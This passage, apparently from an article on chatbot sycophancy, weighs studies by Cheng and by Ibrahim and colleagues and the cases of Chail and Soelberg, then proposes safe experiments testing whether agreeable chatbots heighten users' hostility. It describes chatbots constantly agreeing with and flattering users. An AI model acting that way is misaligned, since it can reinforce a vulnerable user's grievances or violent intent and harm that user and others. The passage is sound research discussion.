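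The experiments help only a little in choosing between these possibilities. In Cheng's studies, the effects persisted after the researchers accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes toward AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties. Both results suggest that agreement affects ordinary people, but the samples probably included few people as isolated as Chail or as deluded as Soelberg. The conversations were also far shorter than those Chail and Soelberg had.

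Constant agreement can therefore plausibly make a violent user more determined, but these studies can't show how often or by how much. To get closer to an answer without endangering anyone, researchers could have participants discuss a real conflict with an agreeable, neutral, or critical chatbot, then compare whether they want revenge or how hostile a message they write to the other person. They could also let participants return to the same grievance for several weeks with the chatbot's memory turned on, and stop the experiment for anyone who began to talk about hurting someone.
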